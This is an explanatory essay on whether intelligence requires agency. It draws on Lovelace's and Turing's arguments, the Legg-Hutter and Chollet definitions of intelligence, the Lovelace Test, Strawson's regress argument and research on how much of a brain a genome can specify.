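# Whether intelligence requires agency, and how genes and upbringing shape cognition

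## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Whether intelligence requires agency is a question in the philosophy of mind, psychology and research on artificial intelligence (AI). Intelligence here means the capacity to solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. Agency means the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment and adjusting to the results. Most people meet the question as an objection that computers cannot really be intelligent, because a program does nothing until someone gives it an input and contains only what people fed it. The usual reply is that people did not make themselves either. Evolution shaped the genes a child starts with, and other people chose the child's language and school, but nobody concludes from this that the child is unintelligent.

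Ada Lovelace raised a version of this objection in 1843, long before electronic computers. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, recall it as the saying that algorithmic systems yield only what is "built into them or fed into them". They consider it increasingly out of date, because language models (networks trained to predict text) now show some ability to generalize to new uses. Even if they are right, this answers only part of the objection, because a system whose outputs go well beyond its data might still start nothing and have no goals of its own.

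The objection contains at least four demands, and a system can meet one while failing the others. One is self-initiation, which means starting activity without an outside prompt. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, points out that ChatGPT starts only when someone prompts it, while animals act on their own. He groups video-game AI with animals, since those programs keep behaving in their virtual world without being prompted. An engineer could easily give a chatbot self-initiation by adding a timer that makes it prompt itself every minute, but few people would call the chatbot more intelligent for that.

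Own goals are ends that a system forms or revises itself, and fewer systems have them. Chai and Railton note that, for now, humans set most of the end goals of AI systems (a passenger names the destination, and the driverless car works out the route), whereas animals and people modify their end goals as well as their plans. Self-bootstrapping is building up one's abilities from a small starting point, largely through experience one generates oneself, as when an infant learns to reach by reaching. Self-origination is being the ultimate source of one's own makeup, including the starting point. No person has done that, and it is hard to see how anything could, since choosing a starting point would already require some makeup to choose with.

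The reply about genes and upbringing defeats the demand for self-origination, because people are intelligent without meeting it. It doesn't defeat the demand for self-initiation, because people who didn't choose their genes still act unprompted. Whether it defeats the demands for own goals and self-bootstrapping depends on facts such as how much a genome can specify and how far children's learning relies on their own activity.

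### Agency comes in degrees

Chai and Railton do not look for a single definition of an agent. They describe agency as a profile over seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. Applied to a thermostat, a bacterium and a person, the profile looks roughly like this:

| Capacity | Thermostat | Bacterium | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours available | One temperature reading | Nearby chemicals | Objects, other people, the past, oneself |
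| Goal-directedness: having goals or values and spending resources on them | Holds a temperature that someone set | Keeps itself intact | Many goals, open to revision |
| Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours | None | Probably none | Weighs likely outcomes |
| Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour | Heater on or off, by a fixed rule | Swim on or turn, by a chemical rule | Chooses among options, sometimes for reasons |
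| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time | None | None | Up to decades ahead |
| Learning: revising expectations when results differ from them | None | Very little | Lifelong |
| Autonomy: doing these things without outside control | Runs unattended, but someone else picks the setting | Feeds and moves unaided | High |

Chai and Railton place a nerve cell and a motion-sensitive light switch at the bottom of the scale. A thermostat does slightly more than the switch, because the heat it turns on changes the temperature it senses next. Dung counts a bacterium as goal-directed in a minimal sense, since it reliably avoids noxious stimuli and biologists can predict its behaviour by attributing a goal to it. A pocket calculator fails the same test because there is no state it keeps seeking out or maintaining.

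Dung lists different dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. For him, a highly autonomous system relies more on learning and less on innate knowledge, because the designer still controls a system whose dispositions were built in. His definition of agency therefore includes part of the argument about genes and upbringing. The reasoning about designers fits animals poorly, since evolution is not a designer with intentions, but Dung classes cats as highly autonomous because they gain new preferences during their lives.

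Some philosophers argue that agency requires intelligence, rather than the other way round. As Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency*, they hold that to act is to act for reasons, and that nothing can have reasons without some understanding. The argument weakens if some primitive actions need no reasons, as may be true of a bacterium's swimming. AI researchers mostly skip the issue. Wong observes that the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents.

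### Two definitions of intelligence

The most general formal definition of intelligence starts from that same picture. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled many expert definitions into one sentence, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

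Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history and gives the next action. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and a reward between 0 and 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a cap that keeps the totals finite. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weighted sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

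Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low on universal intelligence because it collects reward in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought reward scores higher.

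Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula is a definition and not yet a test. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The weights can also be disputed. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal. A different weighting would change the scores but not the role of agency in the definition.

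Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having an objective. They set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence, a reason that concerns measurement more than what intelligence is. Their definition requires an agent, but almost anything that produces outputs qualifies as one, including a program that prints the digits of a fixed number. The environment sends the first signal, so the agent need not initiate anything. The reward comes from outside, so the agent need not have goals of its own. The formula also places no limits on how the agent works inside or where it came from.

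To score highly, though, a system must choose its actions well, not just produce outputs. One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn, while climbing earns nothing at first but a much larger reward on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom. Legg and Hutter make a similar criticism of tests that only involve predicting the next item in a sequence, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". By their definition, a system that chooses actions well can be highly intelligent even if it lacks all four things that the everyday objection requires.

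Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a different worry. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like, so skill alone reveals little about the system. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

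and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks, with more weight on the tasks that the assessor values more. Priors are the share of the information in a good solution that the system holds before training. Experience is the relevant and new information that it receives during training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution remains to be found, given the starting system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

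Suppose two systems each reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. The system with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1 scores 2, while the one with priors of 0.3 and the same experience scores 1. A third system that could do the task before any training scores close to zero, because the task has hardly any generalization difficulty for it.

This definition neither requires agency nor rules it out. Chollet uses "curriculum" for the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, which "can model both teaching and active learning". He leaves open why the system should pursue its goal. A learner that picks its own experiences counts as more intelligent only if it learns more from less experience.

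Chollet's measure of intelligence puts both built-in and fed-in information in the denominator, so a system that was given more scores lower for the same result. If people complain that a machine knows only what it was given, the question is how much it was given and how far it got with it. The same calculation applies to people. Chollet accepts the theory that humans are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, and wants tests to assume the same knowledge for people and machines. He makes an exception for inherited ways of learning, which he counts as intelligence itself, so people get full credit for a learning ability they did nothing to originate.

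The definitions also differ on whether a network that has finished training is intelligent. Legg and Hutter would score it by the reward it collects. Chollet considers it a "skill program", the output of an intelligent process but not itself intelligent. He presents his definition as useful, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, similarly argues that efficiency in acquiring skills is surely a manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably does not reduce to it.

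Chollet's series of tests has moved towards agency. In his original puzzles, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to supply the missing one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a successor made of small interactive environments, in which the test-taker has to explore, model what happens, set goals and plan, without instructions or a stated objective. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and adds that the scoring will compare how efficiently humans and machines use their actions. Even so, setting goals in such a test means discovering an objective that the designers hid, which falls short of having goals of one's own.

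### Part, cause or help

"Requires" also needs a careful definition. *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) distinguishes three roles that one thing can play in another, and *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) applies them to self-generated movement in learning to perceive. A facilitating factor, which the papers call "contextual", affects how something happens but not whether it happens, as stirring affects how fast sugar dissolves in tea. An enabling factor is a cause without which the thing does not occur, as a spark is for a fire. A constitutive factor is part of what the thing is; for example, burning is fuel combining with oxygen.

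Different evidence bears on each role. If learners without agency still acquire an ability, but later or less well, agency was a help. To show that agency enables an ability, an experimenter has to withhold agency while the ability develops, keep everything else the learner receives the same, and find that the ability fails to appear. Keeping everything else the same is hard because a learner who cannot act may also pay less attention. If someone loses agency as an adult and keeps the ability, agency cannot be part of the ability itself, though it may still have been necessary for acquiring it.

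Experiments alone cannot establish a constitutive role, because removing a cause and removing a part both make the ability disappear, so an argument is also needed. Enactivists, who hold that perceiving is itself a skilled activity, argue that a learner without an activity of its own has no standard by which anything counts as success or failure. Bermejo and colleagues endorse this argument. A reward signal seems to supply such a standard from outside, so the argument applies to machines only if a supplied standard does not count. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that the three roles are not clearly distinct. The word "passive" is also ambiguous. Bermejo and colleagues divide activity into initiating, controlling and monitoring a movement, and an experiment can remove one of these while leaving the others.

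### Terms for what a learner starts with and how it learns

A trait is innate if an organism has or develops it without learning it from experience. An innate trait may appear after birth, as adult teeth do. Chollet distinguishes three kinds of innate human traits: reflexes such as an infant's grasp, assumptions about how to learn, and knowledge about the world.

Inductive bias is whatever, apart from the data, makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. In Legg and Hutter's example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but a polynomial that fits all four numbers exactly gives 58. Both answers fit the data, and people choose 10 because they prefer simple rules. Every learner needs some inductive bias because learning from data requires assumptions about the data, which Chollet takes to be the central message of the "No Free Lunch" theorem.

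Pretraining is the first, large-scale training of a network on general data, before developers adapt it to particular uses. Chai and Railton describe such networks as trained "from scratch" by fairly generic learning algorithms. These networks still have inductive bias, because their structure and training procedure favour some solutions over others. People compare pretraining sometimes to evolution and sometimes to schooling. The choice makes less difference than one might expect under Chollet's formula, which adds priors and experience together.

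In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result and adjusts to score higher. Animal trainers use the same method, with treats as the score. The learner's own actions determine much of the experience it learns from, so the process is partly self-bootstrapping, but whoever writes the scoring rule still sets the goal.

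## Turing's child machine and the demand that a mind originate something

In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that existed only on paper. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed it to take its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace added long notes to her translation, and she began one of them by warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote, but it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

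Lovelace accepted that the Analytical Engine could produce new results. In an earlier note she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary formulas and running them on the Engine to get numbers that no one would otherwise have thought of obtaining. But she denied that it had any power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths". A person had to see that an expression was worth calculating, and how to calculate it, before the Engine could find its value. Her objection is therefore about the source of the plan, so a new result from a machine is not enough to answer it.

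### Turing's first replies

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, took up Lovelace's remark a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed a game, now called the Turing Test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed nine objections to the idea that a machine could think, and Lovelace's was the sixth.

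Turing first pointed out that Lovelace lacked evidence that the Engine could learn but had not shown that it couldn't. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed a suitable program could make it imitate any other digital machine, including one that learns.

One version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This early form of the reply about upbringing works only if "really new" means owing nothing to what came before, a standard that a mathematician's theorem would also fail.

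Others claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated what they would do in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine. But he argued that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. He blamed the claim on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. People who know all the rules of chess, for example, still don't know whether White can force a win.

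Turing was right that working out consequences can be a real achievement. But surprise is poor evidence that a machine originated something, because it depends on what the observer expected. For example, a man can be surprised by what he finds in a drawer because he forgot that he put it there.

Turing also compared giving a machine an idea to sending a neutron into an atomic pile. If the pile is below a critical size, the disturbance dies away, as a piano string goes quiet after the hammer strikes it. Above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical size, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds one idea leads to a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be like that. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, but it does separate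 producing many ideas from starting without a prompt, which the objection treats as the same. Even the largest pile in his comparison gets its first neutron from outside, so a mind could be highly productive and still need a prompt.

### An initial state and an education

Turing's fuller answer was that people need not write a thinking program themselves. He guessed that a program good enough for his imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he looked at how an adult mind develops. He named three components: the mind's state at birth, its education, and experience other than education.

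His proposal follows from that division:

1. Write a program that imitates a child's mind instead of an adult's. Turing hoped that this would be easy, because he pictured the child's brain as a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".
2. Educate the program. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that this would take about as much work as educating a human child.
3. See how well it learns, change the program, educate the new version and compare the two.
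4. Keep the better version and repeat.

Turing drew the parallel between the last two steps and evolution himself:

| Evolution | Building a child machine |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutations | Changes to that structure |
| Natural selection | Judgement of the experimenter |

Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Natural selection is a slow way of measuring advantages, and mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would remove it. In this comparison, the machine's structure corresponds to heredity and its lessons to upbringing, so a person and a machine both get their initial structure and their lessons from outside. How much each contributes depends on how much a genome can specify, and Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook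 was only a guess about that. He left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logic.

Turing had already described "unorganised machines" in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. These were networks of simple units, connected more or less at random and then trained to do something useful. He suggested that an infant's cortex is a machine of this kind.

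Turing proposed teaching the child machine with punishment and reward signals, an early version of reinforcement learning. He noted that the signals do not require the machine to have feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Teaching by scores alone is also slow, because each score carries so little information. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. A learner who knows no English needs nearly five yes-or-no answers to identify one letter out of 26, so a verse of a hundred letters would take almost 500. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Suppose the machine has stored "Everything that teacher says is true" as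 a fact. When the teacher tells it to do its homework, it infers that it should, and it starts because its builder designed it to act on any well-established command.

Turing's child machine has no goals of its own at first, since its builder makes it obedient and its teacher picks the task. Turing did let it choose some of its methods. It might learn by induction to avoid a slow method once it had found a quicker one, and he thought such choices distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a feeble one. So the machine contributes its trial responses and some of its working rules, while people supply the starting program, the lessons and the standard of success. Most of this is true of a schoolchild too, although a schoolchild also wants things that no teacher suggested.

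Turing also recommended a random element, since he saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This example doesn't favour his method, because counting up from 51 reaches the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, while picking at random would take 149 tries on average. His reasoning holds better when, as he pictured learning, there are many acceptable answers but an orderly search might have to cross a long stretch without any.

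Turing considered how a machine can change its rules if those rules fix everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules for learning stay the same while the rules it learns come and go, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Turing thought it strange to insist that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He added in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only".

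### The Lovelace Test

Three later researchers thought that Turing had let machines off too lightly. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that his game encourages programmers to trick the judges, and proposed a test of origination instead. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, gives the definition in full. An artificial agent $A$, designed by a person $H$, passes if and only if:

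1. $A$ produces an output $o$, such as a story or a proof;
2. the output comes from processes that $A$ can repeat, and is not a fluke of the hardware;
3. $H$, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how $A$ produced $o$ by appeal to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

The designer may freeze the system, inspect it and spend a year or two on the explanation. Bringsjord imagines that OTTER, a program that searches for logical proofs, settles a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and that newspapers call the program creative. It would still fail the test, because its user could explain the proof completely from how the problem was encoded, the search procedure and the rules of inference.

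His own story-writing program, BRUTUS, fails as well. It can produce the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns," but the sentence's oddity comes from Ferrucci. Research on readers had suggested that bizarre images hold their attention, so he gave the program a stock of bizarre modifiers, including "bleeding," and a grammatical pattern to put them in.

BRUTUS is a fair example of a program that gets credit for what its makers did. But a machine hasn't necessarily originated a result just because nobody can explain it. The blogger tra38's *The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes a passage in which Bringsjord and colleagues accept that an unpredicted result need not be an originated one. A factory robot attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper because of a hardware fault or a programming bug, and some designers see in the mistake the beginnings of a new kind of car, but the robot did not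 invent it. The Lovelace Test excludes the hardware fault because the robot cannot repeat it. But a bug can repeat itself, and if nobody managed to trace it, the robot would pass.

The test also has trouble with outputs that can be explained. If neuroscientists one day explained in full how a composer's brain produced a melody, the melody would still be hers. Whether the designer $H$ can explain an output depends on what $H$ knows, so a machine could pass one year and fail the next without changing, because someone had built better tools for inspecting it. People have no $H$, and if parents and teachers stand in for the designer, every child passes easily. So does a cat, even for an act as simple as knocking a glass off a table.

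*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the system could explain its output given enough time. On this view even learning systems fail, since one can work out what data the output required. Whether the criticism holds depends on how detailed the explanation must be. The makers of a large neural network know its architecture and how they trained it, but they usually can't trace how billions of learned numbers produced one particular sentence. If a general account is enough, every network fails, but if the explanation must trace the particular output, a network can pass with almost anything it writes, including clichés.

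Riedl's version does not consider whether the designer can explain the output. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and a set of conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects conditions that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator adds conditions one at a time until the system fails, and the system's score is the average point of failure over many evaluators, so failures at the fourth, sixth and eighth tests give a score of 6. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass, but current language models routinely handle requests like the talking-cat story. The revised test comes closer to measuring intelligence as the capacity to solve new problems, but it is a weak measure of origination in Lovelace's sense because the evaluator decides what the system is to make.

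One could also lower the standard of origination to what people ordinarily do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that people originate something in nearly every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the circumstances. Language models do this too. Defenders of the Lovelace Test will say that this isn't what they meant by origination, and Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) repeats that surprising results are not the same as creativity. They then have to explain what people have that language models lack. Bringsjord connects creativity with free will. He argues that artificial agents seem to do just what people designed them to do, so it is hard to see how they could originate either artworks or decisions.

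### The regress

If originating a decision means being its ultimate source, there is a well-known argument that people can't do it either. The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the Basic Argument. His subject is moral responsibility, meaning whether anyone ultimately deserves praise or blame. Nothing can be the cause of itself, he argues, but a person would have to be the cause of herself, at least in certain crucial mental respects, to be truly responsible for what she does. So nobody is truly responsible. The part about causing oneself applies to origination as well, and with responsibility left out it runs as follows:

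1. What a person does in a given situation results from the way she then is, including her abilities, habits and values.
2. To be the ultimate source of what she does, she would therefore have to be the ultimate source of the way she is, at least mentally.
3. For that, she would have to have chosen to be that way, and not simply have turned out so.
4. Nobody can choose without something to choose by, such as a preference or a principle.
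5. To be the ultimate source of that preference or principle, she would have to have chosen it as well, using an earlier one.
6. The same applies to the earlier one, and so on without end. No one can complete an infinite series of choices, and everyone's life began with a makeup that they did not choose.
7. So no one is the ultimate source of what they do.

A woman might solve a hard puzzle because she is patient. She may have made herself patient at fifteen, through deliberate practice, because she hated careless mistakes. If she chose to hate them, she had some reason, perhaps admiration for a careful teacher. Within a few steps, the explanation reaches a temperament and a classroom she did not choose.

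The seven steps apply whatever the thinker is made of. A machine's outputs result from its state at the time, and if it modified itself, the modification came from an earlier state that traces back to its makers. So if the demand for self-origination rules out intelligent machines, it rules out intelligent people too. Someone could keep the demand and conclude that nobody is intelligent, much as Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible, but that would remove the contrast between people and machines that the objection depends on.

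Turing's random element may help a machine find solutions, but it does not make the machine the author of itself, any more than a lucky mutation makes an animal the author of its genes. Big Think's *Free Will Is the Wrong Question* quotes Strawson as accepting that random factors may affect how a person turns out, but adding that nobody can be responsible for those effects.

Many philosophers reject the Basic Argument. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman holds that the argument is unsound and that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that true responsibility requires self-creation. He objects to the link between responsibility and self-creation, but the case against demanding that machines originate themselves doesn't use that link. It needs only the claim that self-creation is impossible.

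### What might still separate people from machines

People who accept the regress can still argue that a machine's origins differ from a person's in a way that matters, because a machine has a designer who wanted it for something and a person doesn't. Turing likened the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, but natural selection has no aims. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a version of this argument from a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI, drew on Aristotle's distinction between *physis* (nature) and *techne* (craft), in which natural beings have an internal source of purpose while artefacts get their purposes from outside. In her view, current AI systems remain closer to artefacts, and neither good performance nor examining their internal workings is enough to establish genuine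 agency.

The difference in origin is real, but it is hard to see why it should affect intelligence. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep by choosing which dogs would have puppies, so their judgement shaped the collie as the experimenter's shapes the child machine. The purpose behind the herding instinct was the shepherds', but people don't consider collies less intelligent than wolves for that reason. They compare the two by giving them problems to solve. Korosec-Serfaty's claim concerns agency, where the source of a purpose may well matter more. Even there, a designer's intentions determine what a thing is for, but not whether it could come to have purposes of its own. Some philosophers locate those purposes in the work a living body does to maintain itself, a separate argument that doesn't depend on who made the body.

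A better reply is that people can revise what they were given. Some children of strict parents become lenient parents, and some adults leave the religion they grew up in. In a passage reproduced on the website Sloww, Strawson accepts that people can change themselves in certain respects, but denies that they can do so in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the way they are. Someone who leaves a religion judges it by a value she already had. Revision therefore does not stop the regress, but it may still distinguish people from many machines, because some systems can revise themselves much more than others.

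It matters what a system can revise. Turing expected that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and change their programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", but in that description the purpose stays fixed. At the same symposium Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on the moral status of animals and AI, reserved the term "rational agency" for systems that can reflect on themselves and revise their beliefs and desires in light of reasons. He associates it mainly with adult humans. Infants and most animals presumably lack it but still solve many new problems, so it can't be necessary for intelligence in general. It might still be necessary for some kinds of intelligence, such as the ability to recognise that one has been working on the wrong question.

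Sebo also cautioned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are themselves products of biology, socialization and other outside influences. Any proposed requirement for intelligence can be checked for this double standard by applying it to people, with genes and upbringing in place of code and training data. People fail a requirement of self-origination, but adults, at least, can initiate their own actions and revise their goals. This shows only that requiring those two abilities of AI is not a double standard. Testing whether intelligence depends on them requires comparing learners that differ in how much they start, choose or revise for themselves.

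## How much of a brain a genome can specify

When Turing guessed in 1950 that a child's brain is mostly blank, nobody knew how DNA stores hereditary information, so nobody could say how much of a brain genes might describe. Biologists have since measured the human genome and estimated the number of connections in a brain, and the genome is too small to contain a full wiring diagram.

### Counting the bits

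Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the two. DNA is a string of units called base pairs, and each takes one of four forms, so it carries two bits. The comparison has four steps:

1. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ base pairs. At two bits each, it holds $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte.
2. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons (nerve cells), each with at least $10^3$ synapses (connections to other neurons). That makes $10^{14}$ connections.
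3. A list of connections has to name the neuron at the far end of each one. Picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits.
4. The whole list therefore takes $37 \times 10^{14}$, or $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, bits.

$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{15}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 600{,}000$$

The list would fill about 600,000 genomes. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly more than these figures give, but he chose low figures. Many neurons have more than 1,000 synapses, and his list omits the strength of each connection. A more compact list wouldn't close the gap. If each neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, identifying one would take 17 bits instead of 37, and the list would still fill about 280,000 genomes.

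The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one of 302 neurons takes nine bits, so a list of the worm's connections takes about 63,000 bits. Its genome holds about $2 \times 10^8$ bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*), enough for some 3,000 copies of the list. Zador adds that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, as expected if genes determine nearly every connection. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but the list of human connections is about 60 billion times longer.

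So human genes must give rules for growing connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Genes also encode marker molecules on cell surfaces that guide growing nerve fibres to their destinations. If the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, as some neuroscientists have long suspected, the genome needs to describe that circuit only once. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the genome's limited capacity to pass information about brain wiring from one generation to the next.

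### Why the count does not measure knowledge

The figure of one part in 600,000 measures only the length of a description, and a short description can specify something complex. It therefore doesn't show that genes supply that fraction of a brain and learning supplies the rest. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction and the rules fit on a page, yet the network they specify would beat any human player. Such a network has low Kolmogorov complexity, even if finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. Evolution did a lot of this kind of computation by trying out wiring rules on a vast number of animals.

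The count can also mislead in the other direction. Much of a genome has nothing to do with brains, and the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person. Many bits in the wiring diagram also record unimportant details, such as which of two nearly identical cells a nerve fibre reached. If those details arise by chance during development, they come from neither genes nor learning.

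To find out how much a genome specifies, biologists have to look at what animals can do before they have had a chance to learn. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, using neurons that each fire when the pup is in one particular place. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but the pups learn each particular map. Experiments on newborn chicks go further by controlling everything the chicks see from hatching.

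Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, and argues that natural selection often favours innate abilities over learned ones. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive to breed. Learning is an advantage when surroundings vary too much for genes to encode the right behaviour. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador's conclusion is convincing for spiders and insects but much less so for people, whom he calls an outlier because they spend so long learning. It also concerns what members of a species share. Explaining why people differ requires other evidence, such as studies of twins and adoptees.

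### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short description can encode a useful skill. They used a large artificial neural network to do a task and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the marker molecules of a nerve cell. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the whole large network.

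For the task of recognising handwritten digits, the procedure was:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the weights that the large one has reached.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that the small network generates.
4. Go back to training and repeat the cycle 500 times. Then test a freshly generated large network that has had no training of its own.

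The small network has far too few parameters (adjustable numbers) to memorise every weight, so it has to find regularities in them. The results for digits and for colour photographs were as follows:

| Task | Size of large network | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
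| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | About 1.4 million weights | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing scores 10% on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy on the digits fell to that level, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. They also compressed a network that plays the video game *BeamRider* about 3,500-fold with almost no loss.

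Even 3,500-fold compression is far below the factor of 600,000 for a human brain. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks can be compressed further, because doubling the number of units adds only one digit to each label. That argument gives a minimum size for the small network but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size could generate anything useful. The compression figure also leaves out built-in structure that helped with the photograph task. Engineers had made the large network convolutional beforehand, meaning that it applies the same local pattern detectors all over an image.

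If compression keeps only what is general, the generated networks should also do well on related tasks, and sometimes they did. A network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with a full copy of the trained weights. Both needed about one pass through the training data, compared with about 20 from a random start, although the small network held 92 times fewer numbers than the full copy. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, which picks up simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy.

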